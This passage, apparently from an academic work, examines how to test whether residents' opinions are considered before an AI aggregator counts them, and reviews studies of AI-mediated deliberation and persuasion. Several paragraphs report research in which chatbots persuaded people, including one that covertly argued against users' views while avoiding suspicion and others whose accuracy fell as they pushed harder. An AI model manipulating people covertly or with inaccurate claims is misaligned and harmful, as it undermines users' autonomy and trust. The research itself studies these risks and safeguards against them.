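| Consistency under rewording | Whether a resident answers differently worded questions the same way | Answers to several versions | Whether the versions really ask the same thing |
| Stability | Whether she gives the same answer weeks later | Two interviews | Whether she had a good reason to change, or repeated herself out of habit |
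| Acceptance of consequences | Whether she keeps her view after hearing its likely costs | Answers before and after | How she would react to the actual bill |
| Knowledge of the other side's reasons | How many relevant reasons she can give for the opposing view | Answers in her own words | Whether she has weighed those reasons |
| Access to balanced information | What she could read or hear, and who checked it | Briefings and usage logs | News and conversations elsewhere |
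| Equality of access | Whether people who make a similar effort reach a similar understanding | Time spent, quiz scores, schooling | Why some people had less time or energy |
| Fit with her interests | Whether her choice would make her life go better | Her circumstances and an account of what is good for her | Anything that account leaves out |

The system can use residents' answers to test whether their views are consistent and stable, whether they accept the consequences of those views, and whether they know the other side's reasons. To test access to information, it needs a record of the process that led to the answers, because two residents can give identical answers after very different preparation. Testing whether a view fits a resident's interests also requires a decision about what is good for that person, and people will disagree about that even with complete data.

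### Answers, records and value judgments

To test consistency, the system could ask whether the city should stop charging bus fares and, later, whether it should keep charging them. A resident who says yes to both has contradicted herself. Other rewordings are harder to judge. "Should buses be free?" and "Should taxpayers pay everyone's bus fare?" describe the same policy, but someone who changes her answer may be responding sensibly to the reminder that taxpayers would pay. A language model can write hundreds of variants, so people on both sides of the issue should agree which are equivalent before anyone sees the results.

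A stability test can penalize reflection, because a resident who reads about buses between interviews and changes her mind will fail it. Asking people why they changed their minds would help, but the interviewer also has to avoid reminding them of their earlier answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the persona agents in its debates changed sides when nothing in the conversation stated their starting position. Adding a single line that restated it sharply reduced the number who changed, in all six language models. People may be less suggestible than these agents, but an interviewer that begins with "Last month you favoured free buses" still encourages them to repeat that answer.

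To test acceptance of consequences fairly, the system should tell supporters of free buses about a new levy, and opponents about the jobs that some residents can't take because they can't afford the fare.

An AI aggregator makes access to information easier to record, because it can log every argument it showed a resident and every question she asked, though not what she heard on the radio or from family. The log also doesn't show whether the arguments were balanced. Both sides could check the briefing for balance in advance. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a further check by comparing a language model's influence on people's views with the opinion shifts in deliberative polls.

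To test equality of access, the designers could compare residents who spent the same time on the briefing and see whether those with less schooling understood less of it. If they did, the system could rewrite the briefing in plainer language or explain it aloud. This could greatly help a resident who left school at sixteen, but it makes balance harder to check, because 1,000 residents may each have had a different briefing.

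The system could also calculate part of a resident's interest. If she takes two $2 bus trips a week, free buses would save her $208 a year, and a levy of $8 a month would cost her $96. She would be $112 better off, so answering no appears to conflict with her interests. But she might think it unfair to charge households that no bus serves, or worry that the buses will be too crowded. Marking her answer as a mistake would make the system a guardian in Dahl's sense. The system would do better to show her the calculation and ask whether it changes her mind.

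### The choice questionnaire

Dutch researchers built an instrument that combined several of these tests long before language models existed. In the early 1980s, the Netherlands held a national debate on whether to expand nuclear power, and its organizers wanted to know what a representative sample of the public would choose after learning what each option involved. Neijens, De Ridder and Saris (1992), in *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, describe the choice questionnaire that they designed for this purpose. It worked as follows:

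1. An interviewer visited each respondent, went through a practice example and left a booklet for a week.
2. The booklet had a card for each of six options: natural gas, oil, coal, nuclear power, wind and energy conservation. Each card listed between six and nine consequences and how likely they were. Where experts disagreed, the card gave the different opinions.
3. The respondent marked each consequence as unimportant, an advantage or a disadvantage, and gave a number for its size. A consequence that was neither great nor small counted as 400.
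4. She added up the advantages and disadvantages of each option.
5. She chose three of the six options. Any three would supply enough energy, and the booklet gave no rule for turning the totals into a choice.

The card for natural gas, for example, listed slightly higher electricity prices, extra revenue for the treasury, limited world reserves and small contributions to climate change and acid rain. A committee with members from opposing sides of the debate decided the final wording.

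Neijens and colleagues called a choice consistent if the three options a person picked were the ones that came out best in her own ratings. There were twenty possible combinations, so someone choosing at random would have had a 5 percent chance of picking the right one. The researchers compared people who received different amounts of help:

| What people had before choosing | Consistent choices |
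|---|---|
| No information | 37% |
| Information only | 48% |
| Information, and a request to rate each consequence | 57% |
| Information, ratings and totals for each option | 68% |

Most people who chose without information and rated the consequences afterwards had picked options that did not fit their own ratings. Information alone reduced this mismatch less than having people rate the consequences and add up their ratings. This suggests that an AI aggregator should not only send people a good briefing but also help them apply it.

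The 68 percent is harder to interpret, because people who have just added up their totals can be consistent simply by picking the three highest. That is not a problem if the ratings reflect real thought. Neijens and colleagues worried that people might have rated everything about an option favourably because they had already chosen it. The ratings on each card should then have risen and fallen together, but their average correlation was only 0.20. Careless ratings would also produce low correlations, so someone who wrote down random numbers and then picked the highest totals would have passed both the consistency check and the correlation check. The researchers also looked for careless ratings, for example by checking whether people had rated purely harmful consequences as advantages, and concluded that most ratings made sense.

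The questionnaire changed many people's choices. Of the respondents who chose both before and after reading the booklet, 48 percent replaced at least one of their three options, though nobody replaced all three. About four in five people completed every task. They were only slightly younger and better educated than those who didn't, so the method reached a much broader public than a weekend event in Dallas would. It also leaves a record of why people chose as they did, which Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire* describes as an advantage over a referendum.

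Van der Salm, van Knippenberg and Daamen later reported in *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997) that giving respondents different information led to significantly different choices. This is good evidence that people use the information they are given, so it matters who writes it.

In *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (van Knippenberg and Daamen, 1996), 991 Dutch people were given information and chose two of six energy options. Two months later, the researchers asked 202 of them to choose again without the information. On average, the least-educated respondents had replaced 1.13 of their two options, compared with 0.51 for the most educated. Van Knippenberg and Daamen point out that better-educated people may have steadier preferences whatever questionnaire they fill in. But the least-educated group also reported that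 the questionnaire had changed their opinions the most. An aggregator that kept only stable answers would therefore discard more answers from the people who felt they had learned something from the questionnaire.

An AI version could do the arithmetic and answer questions about the cards. Unlike a printed booklet, it could also point out when a resident's choice doesn't fit her ratings and ask which she meant, so that she could change either one.

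### Argument repertoire

The choice questionnaire gives people reasons on both sides to judge, while argument repertoire tests whether they can come up with the reasons themselves. Cappella, Price and Nir introduced it during the 2000 American presidential campaign (*Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, 2002). According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, they first asked people whether they felt favourable or unfavourable towards each of the main parties, then had them write down why, and why other people might feel the opposite. Each relevant reason, on either side, earned one point.

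A resident who supports free buses might say that they would reduce traffic and help people on low pay get to work. If she adds that opponents worry about the levy and overcrowding, she scores four. "I just like buses" scores nothing, because a relevant reason must be one that people in public debate would recognize as plausible.

The total number of reasons a person gives can hide whether they understand the opposing view. Elena, who read only the repeal campaign's material on the Washington tax, might give six reasons for repeal and none against it, and she would score higher than a neighbour who gave two on each side. A system that tests understanding of the opposing view should report the two counts separately.

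Cappella and colleagues did not check whether the reasons were true, whether people had evidence for them or whether they fitted together. They based the measure on the work of the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who did ask for evidence, but this required face-to-face interviews with a series of follow-up questions, which are impractical in a large survey. An AI interviewer could ask every resident "What makes you think so?" at little cost, so it might improve on the survey version. Scoring the replies would still be difficult, because a resident can have a good reason for a claim without being able to cite evidence for it.

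High scorers tend to be better educated, older, more interested in politics and more committed to their party. People can know the other party's arguments well because they enjoy rebutting them, so someone can score high without ever having considered changing sides.

Jang and colleagues adapted argument repertoire and other measures of discussion quality for scoring by language models, and applied them to debates between persona agents. Over three rounds, the agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. But groups in which no agent changed its position scored at least as high as the others on every measure except appeals to the common good. Agents that never saw each other's contributions scored at least as high as real debaters on justification, respect and the common good. An aggregator therefore can't use these scores to determine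 whether anyone took the opposing reasons into account.

The study also found that one of the models, GPT-6-sol, rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while models from other companies gave them 1.95. If an aggregator helps residents put their reasons into words, a different system should probably grade those reasons.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and colleagues compared nineteen deliberative forums using the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether a group's members connect reasons to policies in the same way. Participants rate their agreement with around 20 to 40 statements about an issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. In the Australian citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, one consideration was "Erosion from the Bloomfield Track is permanently damaging the coral reefs", and the policies ranged from paving the road to closing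 it.

For each pair of participants, a researcher calculates two correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations (c) and one between their rankings of the policies (p). Each runs from 1, when the two people put everything in the same order, to −1, when their orders are exactly opposite. As Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the formula, the index for a group with n pairs is

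DRI = 1 − (2/n) × (sum of |c − p| over all pairs)

Take three residents who have each rated statements about buses and ranked five policies:

| Pair | c (considerations) | p (policies) | Gap between c and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Cal | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cal | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Ana and Cal disagree about almost everything, but they are the most consistent pair because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the issue. Ben and Cal lower the index because they see the issue differently but want fairly similar policies. The index can therefore be high even when a group is far from consensus.

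A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and a group that answers at random scores about 0. The formula allows scores below −1, although Flechtner gives that as the lower limit. If two people rated every statement identically and ranked the policies in opposite orders, the gap would be 2 and the index would be −3.

The index for the jury on the Bloomfield Track rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had agreed on a good deal from the start, but their policy preferences did not reflect this, which Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to misleading claims from both environmentalists and developers. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In a Swedish study, it also rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the questionnaires, so answering the questions twice does not seem to be enough to raise it.

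The index rests on strong assumptions, including that the statements cover what matters to people. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every statement, but Ben lives two miles from the nearest bus stop. He may reasonably rank free buses lower than she does, but the index counts this as inconsistency unless a statement covers that difference. The correlations also weight every statement equally, although one resident may care only about the levy.

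The abstract of *Deliberative reason index*, a chapter on the method, says the index is best understood as a property of the group. Researchers can calculate a score for one person from the pairs she belongs to, but that score depends on who else is in the group. Cal's score is 0.3, but it would rise to 0.8 if Ben left, even if Cal's answers stayed the same. An aggregator can use the index to compare a group before and after a discussion, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether Cal's opinion should count.

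A group can also reach a perfect score without anyone thinking. Suppose half the residents copy all their ratings and rankings from one campaign's leaflet, and the other half copy theirs from an opposing campaign's leaflet, which reverses every item. Then c and p are both 1 within each camp and both −1 between the camps, so every gap is zero and the index is 1. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that pressure to conform normally lowers the index, because people conform on policies without changing their reasons, though they accept that conformity on both would raise it. They also point out that participants answer in private and that pairs who still disagree become more consistent too. This is a fair defence of the results from their forums, where participants had no leaflet to copy.

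In *deliberr*, Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) provide free software that calculates the index, tests whether a group's score could be due to chance, and gives the same questionnaires to language models. Flechtner reports that in their earlier study, 54 models scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.34 for people who had deliberated.

Flechtner also had groups of five agents, using models from late 2025, discuss twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the quality of their discussions averaged 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll. But when Flechtner gave the agents detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same experiments as a public benchmark, adds that the effect was negative on ethically complex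 topics. Newer models may do better, but the gap between the two measures is a warning for anyone building an aggregator, because a polite, well-argued transcript is weak evidence that the speakers have connected their reasons to their conclusions.

### Three results for the same buses

In the city example, the system tells all 1,000 residents that free buses would require a levy of $8 a month on each household. Of the 680 who said yes, 250 switch to no, so only 43 percent are now in favour. The system then rewords the question, interviews everyone again six weeks later, and keeps only the answers that stayed the same both times. That leaves 310 yes and 240 no, so a majority of the remaining answers favour free buses.

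| Which answers count | Yes | No | Not counted | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 680 | 320 | 0 | 68% |
| Answers after hearing about the levy | 430 | 570 | 0 | 43% |
| Only those that also survived rewording and a second interview | 310 | 240 | 450 | 56% |

The majority came back because the filter removed 330 of the 570 people who had said no, but only 120 of the 430 who had said yes. Many of the 330 may have switched when they heard about the levy and not yet made up their minds. The council could use the same interviews to justify either decision by choosing which row to publish.

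Neither 43 nor 56 percent is clearly what residents would conclude after more thought. The 43 percent includes many people who had only just heard about the levy, and the system never told the 320 original opponents about any drawback of keeping fares. The 56 percent would be right if the 450 people left out eventually split the same way as the 550 who remain. Free buses would have a majority among all 1,000 only if at least 191 of the 450 settled on yes. Only 120 of them favoured the plan after hearing about the levy, and the tests don't show which way the others are leaning.

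The filter also keeps some people it is supposed to remove. A resident who answers at random has a one in two chance of repeating her answer when the system rewords the question, and the same chance at the second interview, so she has a one in four chance of passing both tests. If 200 of the 1,000 residents answered at random, about 50 of them would be among the 550 whose opinions the system reports as firm. Adding tests would catch more of them, but would also remove more thoughtful people who fail just one. Someone with a 90 percent chance of passing each test has only a 59 percent chance of passing five.

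### Filtering and equal votes

Discarding answers conflicts with another of Dahl's criteria, voting equality. In the 1989 wording that O'Flynn and Sood quote, each citizen's choice must count equally at the decisive stage, and "these choices, and only these choices, must be taken into account". If the council has promised to do whatever the aggregator reports, the 450 residents have lost their vote. If the report is only advice, the decisive stage comes later, when the council votes, and Dahl's rule does not strictly apply. But the councillors would still be relying on a majority calculated without nearly half of the people interviewed.

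The case for filtering is serious, since random answers can hide what people with a settled view want. Pollsters already leave out people who answer "don't know", and few voters complain. The filter applies the same tests to everyone, and a resident who fails could pass next time.

The same tests can be much harder for some people than others, though. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 residents left school early, and 160 of them pass, compared with 390 of the other 600. The early leavers' share of the count falls from 40 percent to 29. The Dutch results on stability suggest this kind of gap is likely. The system could correct for it by counting each of the 160 as about 1.6 people, which would restore the group's share to 40 percent. The 240 who failed would still have no influence on the result, like the low scorers in Brennan's enlightened preference voting.

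The council could get most of the benefit of the tests without removing anyone. The system could report that 31 percent of residents are settled in favour, 24 percent are settled against and 45 percent are unsettled. Yankelovich's mushiness index had a similar purpose. Councillors would learn that neither side has a settled majority. If the decision can wait, they should spend the time helping the 450 unsettled residents learn more. If it can't, they should count everyone's latest answer equally and admit that many of those answers may change.

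The tests could also help residents directly. When a resident's answers conflict, the system can point out the conflict, ask what they think now, and count the reply even if it is still inconsistent. This gives people the opportunity Dahl wanted them to have to discover and validate their choice, without requiring them to pass a test before they can vote.

### Coaching people to pass

If only some answers count, campaigns will teach their supporters to give those answers. Opponents of free buses could hand out a card that reads: "Say no however they ask. Say no again in six weeks. If they ask why anyone would disagree, mention traffic, low-paid workers and clean air." A resident who memorized it would pass the tests for consistency and stability and give three reasons for the other side, without having thought about buses. If the card added "Say you know about the workers who can't afford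 the fare," the resident would also pass the test for acceptance of consequences.

Opponents could win more easily by coaching people than by persuading them. To overturn the first result, in which 680 residents said yes, they would have to change the minds of 181 people. To overturn the filtered result of 310 to 240, they would only have to find 71 of the 330 opponents whose answers the system discarded and teach them to answer consistently. Free buses would then lose by one vote, although nobody had changed their mind. Groups with money and membership lists can do this far more easily than bus passengers who have never met.

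The more elaborate instruments are open to coaching too. A supporter of nuclear power filling in the choice questionnaire could give it high ratings, add a few low ones so the pattern looks natural, and make sure nuclear power gets the highest total. A campaign leaflet that supplied both considerations and policy rankings would raise the Deliberative Reason Index. Residents may not need a campaign, since a chatbot can write plausible reasons for both sides during the interview.

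An AI interviewer could make coaching harder by asking questions that no card covers, such as which opposing argument a resident finds hardest to answer, or what she would give up to pay the levy. But articulate people can improvise an answer to almost anything, and a bus driver who has thought hard about the issue might manage only a few words. The interviewer could also check whether a resident opened the briefing, but a log of forty minutes' reading may mean only that she left the page open while she made dinner.

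Coaching and learning are also hard to separate. A card with the true cost of the levy and the best argument on the other side gives residents some of the information Dahl thought they should have. Some who memorize it may start to wonder whether the other side is right. The system can't distinguish them from the rest by their answers, because they would all recite the same three reasons in the interview.

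Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for campaigns to prepare, but a resident whose answer the system threw out would then have no way to find out why or to object. Counting everyone's final answer removes most of the reason for secrecy, because people no longer have to pass the tests to be counted. Campaigns might still coach people to sound more settled than they are, so that the council thinks opinion is firm, but they could change the count only by persuading residents to change their answers.

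## What happens when AI informs and questions real people

If a city council counts every resident's latest answer, it has good reason to help residents think before they give it. An AI system could explain what free buses would cost, ask a resident what she would give up to pay for them, or help her discuss the plan with people who disagree. She would still do the reflecting herself, as Yankelovich required, and would have the kind of opportunity Dahl wanted. But a system that helps people think can also push them towards a conclusion. To judge such a system, researchers need to check whether people know more after using it, and whether their views change and stay changed.

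### Questions before a discussion

One approach is for the system to ask questions and leave the answers to the person. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this on 1,173 Americans, who read a short neutral account of one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and said where they stood. The researchers then assigned them at random to spend seven minutes in one of three ways:

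- Some chatted with a language model that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It stayed neutral, kept its replies to two or three sentences, and told anyone who wanted facts to look them up.
- Some wrote down their answers to similar questions, without AI.
- The control group watched an unrelated video.

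Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, and a language model graded the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their positions. Groups that had talked with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62 percent of them did better than the typical control group. Groups that had written answers on their own did no better than the control groups. The AI helped mainly in groups whose members had disagreed from the start.

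The same language model asked the questions and graded the discussions. Li and colleagues compared its grades with a second model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages. Both checks largely supported the grades. Still, people who have just spent seven minutes with the model may pick up ways of arguing that it scores highly.

The changes of view are easier to interpret, because participants reported them directly:

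| | Talked with AI | Wrote alone | Watched video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, against and neutral before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

About one in six people in the control group changed their answer after watching a video that had nothing to do with the policy, as Converse would have expected. The AI's questions therefore probably account for only about 13 of the 30 people in 100 who changed their answers after being asked them. By the end of the discussion, all three groups had changed by about the same amount and in the same direction. This is good evidence that the AI didn't steer people, and it suggests that the AI mostly brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. That could still be useful to someone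 like Dale, who can spare seven minutes but has no discussion group to go to.

The experiment took about half an hour and had no follow-up, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. Participants rated their own understanding, but they weren't tested on what they knew. Those who had written alone rated their understanding lower than the control group did, probably because trying to explain a policy exposes gaps. Before the discussion, they also took slightly more extreme positions than the control group did.

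### Learning and feeling informed

People's ratings of their own learning are a weak substitute for a test. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who used a chatbot for voting advice mostly agreed that they now understood politics better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But those who already viewed AI positively reported larger gains, so the ratings may partly measure how much they liked the chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) describes a better design. People in the United States and India answered questions about an issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot, and separately rated their confidence. Knowledge and confidence need separate measures because a conversation can make people more confident without teaching them anything.

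A knowledge test would still not show whether people had weighed what they learned. The experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Participants divide weight among four priorities before and after each of several processes, including an interview with an AI and a debate with four persona agents. A city could similarly ask residents to divide a fixed budget between cheaper fares, more frequent buses and lower taxes, so that anyone who wants all three has to make trade-offs.

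### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also mediate between people. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It uses two language models and works as follows:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
2. The first model drafts several possible group statements.
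3. The second model predicts how strongly members would endorse each draft, and the system looks for one that most of them would accept.
4. Members write critiques, and the system revises the statement to take account of them.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the statements won more approval after group members had criticized them, and that groups were less divided at the end than at the start. When the system worked from the opinions alone, it weighted minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but after the critiques it tended to give those views too much weight.

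People can endorse the same statement without settling their disagreement. Supporters and opponents of free buses might both accept "The city should make buses affordable without placing an unfair burden on households", because it leaves out the $8 levy. Searching for statements people will endorse does not push a model to mention the levy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses a related objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

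*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator doesn't reduce the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate for them, which saves them time but means they don't do the reflecting themselves. The trial by Li and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Habermas Machine, uses AI only to prepare people for a conversation with each other. In an older experiment, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an AI suggested rewordings during political arguments. People could send the suggestion, edit it or keep their own words, and the conversations improved.

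### Whose views a summary loses

If a state legislature received forty thousand comments about an income tax, it would need a summary to make much use of them, and any summary leaves things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines what AI summaries omit. The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarize them. Another 4,500 people rated summaries, which helped train a model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured each person's opinion.

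The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score.

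The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers picked people at random instead. There was almost no overlap between the people with unusual opinions and those who felt they were in a minority. People with unusual opinions often didn't realize it, while many who felt they were in a minority held common views but expressed them hesitantly. One of these, for example, wasn't sure whether tariffs would do good or harm and thought more data was needed.

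Losing hesitant answers is a particular problem for an AI aggregator. In the free-bus example, 45 percent of residents were unsettled, so a summary that mostly represented confident people would make opinion look firmer than it was. Some of the gap may come from the scoring model, because it is hard to judge whether a summary captures "I'm not sure". The model agreed with human raters better than general-purpose language models did, but its correlation with them was only about 0.48.

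The summaries improved only until the models had read about 100 opinions. A legislature with forty thousand comments should therefore probably summarize them in batches, report how many people expressed doubt, and have staff read some of the comments that fit the summaries worst.

### What governments use

Summarizing is also one of the most common uses of AI in public consultation. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 review produced with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, covers 50 cases from 22 countries. The most widespread tools sort and summarize what people submit, answer questions about how to take part, or translate. Governments mostly adopt them ad hoc or as pilots. The OECD found the cases through desk research and warns that the findings may not apply more widely.

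The review's chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes Consult, the British government's own AI tool for finding themes in consultation responses. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one that attracts 30,000 responses typically occupies 25 analysts for three months. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and sped up the review of responses, but it had difficulty detecting when a theme was missing. Using it for every consultation would save an estimated £20 million a year.

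Other cases are closer to helping people reflect. Chile's Senate used Stanford's online platform for a three-day discussion of pensions and health care among 514 people, with an automated facilitator sharing out speaking time. In Finland, over 18,000 people responded to statements on Polis, a platform that maps where participants agree and disagree. In Bogotá, a chatbot on WhatsApp helps residents use the city's participation platform. The benefits in the OECD's cases are mainly saved staff time and easier access. These are worth having, but they don't show that people's opinions became better considered.

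The OECD also accepts that AI can't repair the weak connection between consultation and policy. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Yankelovich thought people avoid difficult choices when they believe they have no say. If he was right, a council that wants residents to think hard about a bus levy should first promise to explain how their answers affected its decision.

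### When informing becomes persuading

A system that gives people facts can change their minds by choosing which facts to give. To measure how far this can go, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

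The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Because facts persuade so well, it is difficult to tell an informative system from a persuasive one, since both supply a lot of them. They differ in whether the facts are true and whether they come from both sides.

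Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness increased. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

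Errors can also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that uneven inaccuracies can spread even when researchers instruct the models to be truthful. A system that gives both sides equal space could still present less accurate information for one of them.

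*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people are poor at noticing these errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought the other side had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, which is another reason to distrust self-rated learning.

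That study compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Most of the change had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders as a group fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

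All these participants had agreed to have a political conversation, which users of ordinary chatbots rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open argument on the subject. In a hypothetical referendum, the covert version would shift 1 percent of the vote and the open argument 21 percent. The covert version had few opportunities to argue its case, and four in ten of its users never saw it mention basic income.

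This is reassuring about everyday chatbots but not about AI aggregators, because an aggregator that interviews every resident about buses creates the focused conversation that is rare in ordinary life. In a closer test from the same study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a balanced account of social media's pros and cons and the other half a more positive one. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. If a council's system had a similar slant, the effect could easily last until the council voted.

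### Whether the view is the person's own

A conversation can influence an opinion without making it suspect. Ruth's brother-in-law influenced her view of the Washington tax and probably helped her understand the tax better. If he is wrong, he misleads one voter, but an AI system that talks to a whole city can make the same mistake with everyone. Those errors won't cancel out when people's opinions are added up.

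How long an opinion lasts doesn't show whether the person worked it through. The AI's effects had largely faded after several months, but so had the changes among the people who spent a weekend deliberating in Dallas. Willingness to act on a view doesn't prove that it is the person's own, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

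A council could measure the system's influence by varying the order of the facts. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 residents to two equal groups and gives both the same facts, but starts one group's interview with the levy and the other's with workers who can't afford the fare. If 45 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second end up in favour, the order has changed the result by about 15 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points between groups of this size. The council should then hesitate to report either figure as what residents think.

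This test measures influence on the total but can't identify which residents the system influenced. Transcripts can't identify them either, because people help steer their own conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of researchers assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. Similarly, if residents who heard a lot about overcrowding turned against free buses, they may have asked about it because they already had doubts.

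A more useful check for an individual is to challenge her view after the conversation. The system could tell her which of its claims turned out to be wrong and ask whether she still agrees, or let her hear the best opposing case from a person it doesn't control. If she keeps her view and can explain why in her own words, she has done at least some of the validating that Dahl had in mind. If she drops her view after one claim is corrected, her support depended on the system's mistake.

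### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The simplest safeguard is a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model meant to change their political views. Some first read a short notice saying that such models can present information selectively and that people can instruct them to persuade. The notice reduced changes of view by about 48 percent without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference.

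In these experiments, the model was in fact being used to persuade people. The same notice might also make people discount an honest, balanced briefing. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find out how to protect people from manipulation without losing the benefits of accurate AI. A council could reduce the risk that residents discount an honest briefing by telling them who wrote it and which groups on each side had checked it.

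Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies also helps. In the 2026 persuasion study, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It was also 4.2 points less persuasive, which made it no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. People felt they had learned less, but this may be a smaller loss than it sounds, because they had also felt they learned a lot from false claims.

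The trial by Li and colleagues suggests a third safeguard, in which the AI asks questions and another source provides the facts. For the bus plan, that source could be a printed booklet that both supporters and opponents have approved. Everyone would get the same facts, so the two sides would have one text to check instead of a thousand conversations, and the AI would only help residents think about what they had read. A trial of this arrangement should include a group that gets only the booklet. If the council goes ahead with free buses, the researchers should also interview residents again after a few months of paying the levy, when residents will find out whether they really accept it.

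## Whether AI can predict where people's reflection would lead

Reading a booklet and answering an AI's questions about free buses takes time, and some residents, such as Dale the delivery driver, have little to spare. A council could try to save them that time by having persona agents predict what each resident would conclude. To do this, a system needs to reproduce what people think now, how information changes their opinions, and how discussing the issue with each other changes them.

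Researchers can test these abilities separately, and a model may have one without the others. For example, it could correctly report what most Republicans thought about refugees in 2019 and still fail to predict how far they would change their minds over a weekend of deliberation in Dallas.

### Reproducing present opinion

Jang and colleagues tested the first ability with 640 Korean personas, each with an age, sex, education, region and short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the share choosing a given position differed from the real figure by an average of 31 percentage points. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

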